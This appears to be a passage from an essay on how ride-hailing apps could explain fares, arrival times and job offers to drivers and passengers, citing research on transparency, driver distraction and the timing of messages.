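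Drivers increased their weekly hours by 8.6 to 33.3%, depending on the statistical model. But Lyft introduced the fare breakdown together with a guarantee that drivers would receive at least 70% of what passengers paid each week, after outside fees. The increase was larger among drivers who had previously received a smaller share and among those less tolerant of uncertainty. This suggests that the guarantee caused much of the increase, since it helps these drivers most. Li and colleagues also found some evidence that the breakdown led drivers to behave strategically in ways that Lyft had not intended. They measured hours and earnings, so their results don't show whether drivers understood their pay any better. The breakdown shows how Lyft divides a fare, but not why its pricing system set that fare.

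Drivers have good reason to want that second kind of explanation. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK and found that pay and job allocation became less predictable after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. For *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), nine Uber and Lyft drivers each spent about an hour and a half marking up printed screenshots of the apps' automated decisions. A taxi company could use this inexpensive method to find out which terms drivers misread before testing an explanation on a larger scale.

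Simulating drivers costs even less. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), language models play ride-hailing drivers who decide every 15 minutes whether to accept an offer to move to another zone. Only some have access to the platform's rules. The models must also predict how much the offered move will pay. This would be a good question for real drivers, because it has a right answer that they have a strong interest in knowing. But language models process the whole prompt and never have to watch the road, so their answers can't show whether a tired driver would use the same information.

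### Real passengers and arrival times

Evidence from paying passengers is even scarcer. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that the company's estimated arrival times come from past trips and depend on factors such as traffic patterns, time of day, weather and city events. This general information is useful, but it applies to every ride, so a passenger whose estimate has just risen from 21 to 27 minutes can't tell from it which factor was responsible.

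An app could also give more specific reasons. *A First Look at Predictability and Explainability of Pre-request Passenger Waiting Time* (2025) studies how long passengers of a large ride-hailing company wait for a car. One of its measures is availability, the number of free drivers per request in a given hour. With 30 free drivers and 40 requests, availability would be 0.75, which an app could express as "There are fewer free drivers than passengers right now." But availability doesn't fully explain waiting times, which in the company's data varied more between 8 and 9 am than in other hours with similar availability.

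Passengers may also make different comparisons from the app. *HCRide* (2025), which draws on interviews and more than a million ride orders, reports that passengers want their waiting times to be fair relative to those of other people nearby at about the same time. Someone who waits nine minutes while the neighbours wait four would probably not be reassured that the city-wide average is ten. A background set of recent requests from the same neighbourhood would therefore give a more relevant comparison for waiting times than the city-wide average.

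### How much time a driver has

Drivers often have only seconds to read an explanation of a job offer. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) reports that drivers of on-demand minibuses in Atlanta took a median of 18 seconds to respond to a trip request, which arrived as a pop-up message with a sound. The average was 43 seconds because some drivers responded very late, in extreme cases taking longer than they needed to reach the passenger.

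The driver's text for the invented trip has about 70 words. At four words per second, reading it takes nearly 18 seconds, as long as the median driver took for the entire response. A taxi travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 250 metres in that time. The text is therefore unsuitable for a job offer and unsafe to read while driving. ADESSE's explanations are even less suitable, since players with nothing else to do took about twice as long to choose a move.

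Reading the text aloud would let drivers keep their eyes on the road, but it could still distract them. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) cites several studies in which in-car voice systems caused measurable distraction. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis on explanations by automated cars, concludes that the benefit of these explanations depends on how much spare attention and mental capacity a person has. An offer should therefore be one short line, such as "Main station, 21 minutes, $24", and the reasons can wait until the car is parked.

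### When to speak to a passenger

Passengers can read safely, but they may be busy. Hamid and colleagues studied this with 41 people who wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in a simulated self-driving car. They watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with regular breaks, or watched a video. In one condition, a voice immediately commented on every event, such as the car stopping for a pedestrian. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

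Participants found the selective voice more appropriate and much less disruptive, and they trusted both voices about equally. Some of the benefit must come from hearing fewer messages, but the study can't show how much because it did not include a voice that skipped messages at random. The researchers also decided in advance what the selective voice would do in each of the six situations, so the results don't show that a program could make these decisions itself. They suggest, however, that an app can leave out many explanations without losing the passenger's trust.

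A passenger with 24 minutes to catch a train needs to know about changes that affect the plan. If the estimate rises from 21 to 27 minutes, the app should report it immediately, while there is still time to rebook, and show the reasons if the passenger taps on the message. If the estimate rises only to 22, it is better not to send a message. The taxi model can't provide such updates, so the company would need a second model with live traffic data.

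Research on trains also suggests that timing matters. *Modelling and evaluating travel information during disruptions* (2025) cites studies in which the availability of information affected how long a journey felt, how satisfied passengers were and what they decided to do. It estimates the benefits for Swedish commuters from delay statistics and existing estimates of the value of passengers' time, but does not test any messages on commuters.

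These considerations lead to a different amount of detail at each point of a trip:

| Moment | Passenger | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Before booking or accepting | Estimate, range and one sentence of reasons | One line with the destination, time and pay |
| While the car is moving | A message only if a change affects the passenger's plans | Nothing to read |
| When the car is parked | The full reasons on request | The full reasons, a map and what-if estimates |

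The driver's column needs testing most, because a mistake there can cause an accident. A company could start in a driving simulator, giving some drivers the one-line offer and others the full text, and recording how long they look away from the road and how late they brake. Only a version that does no worse than the current job offer should go into a real taxi.
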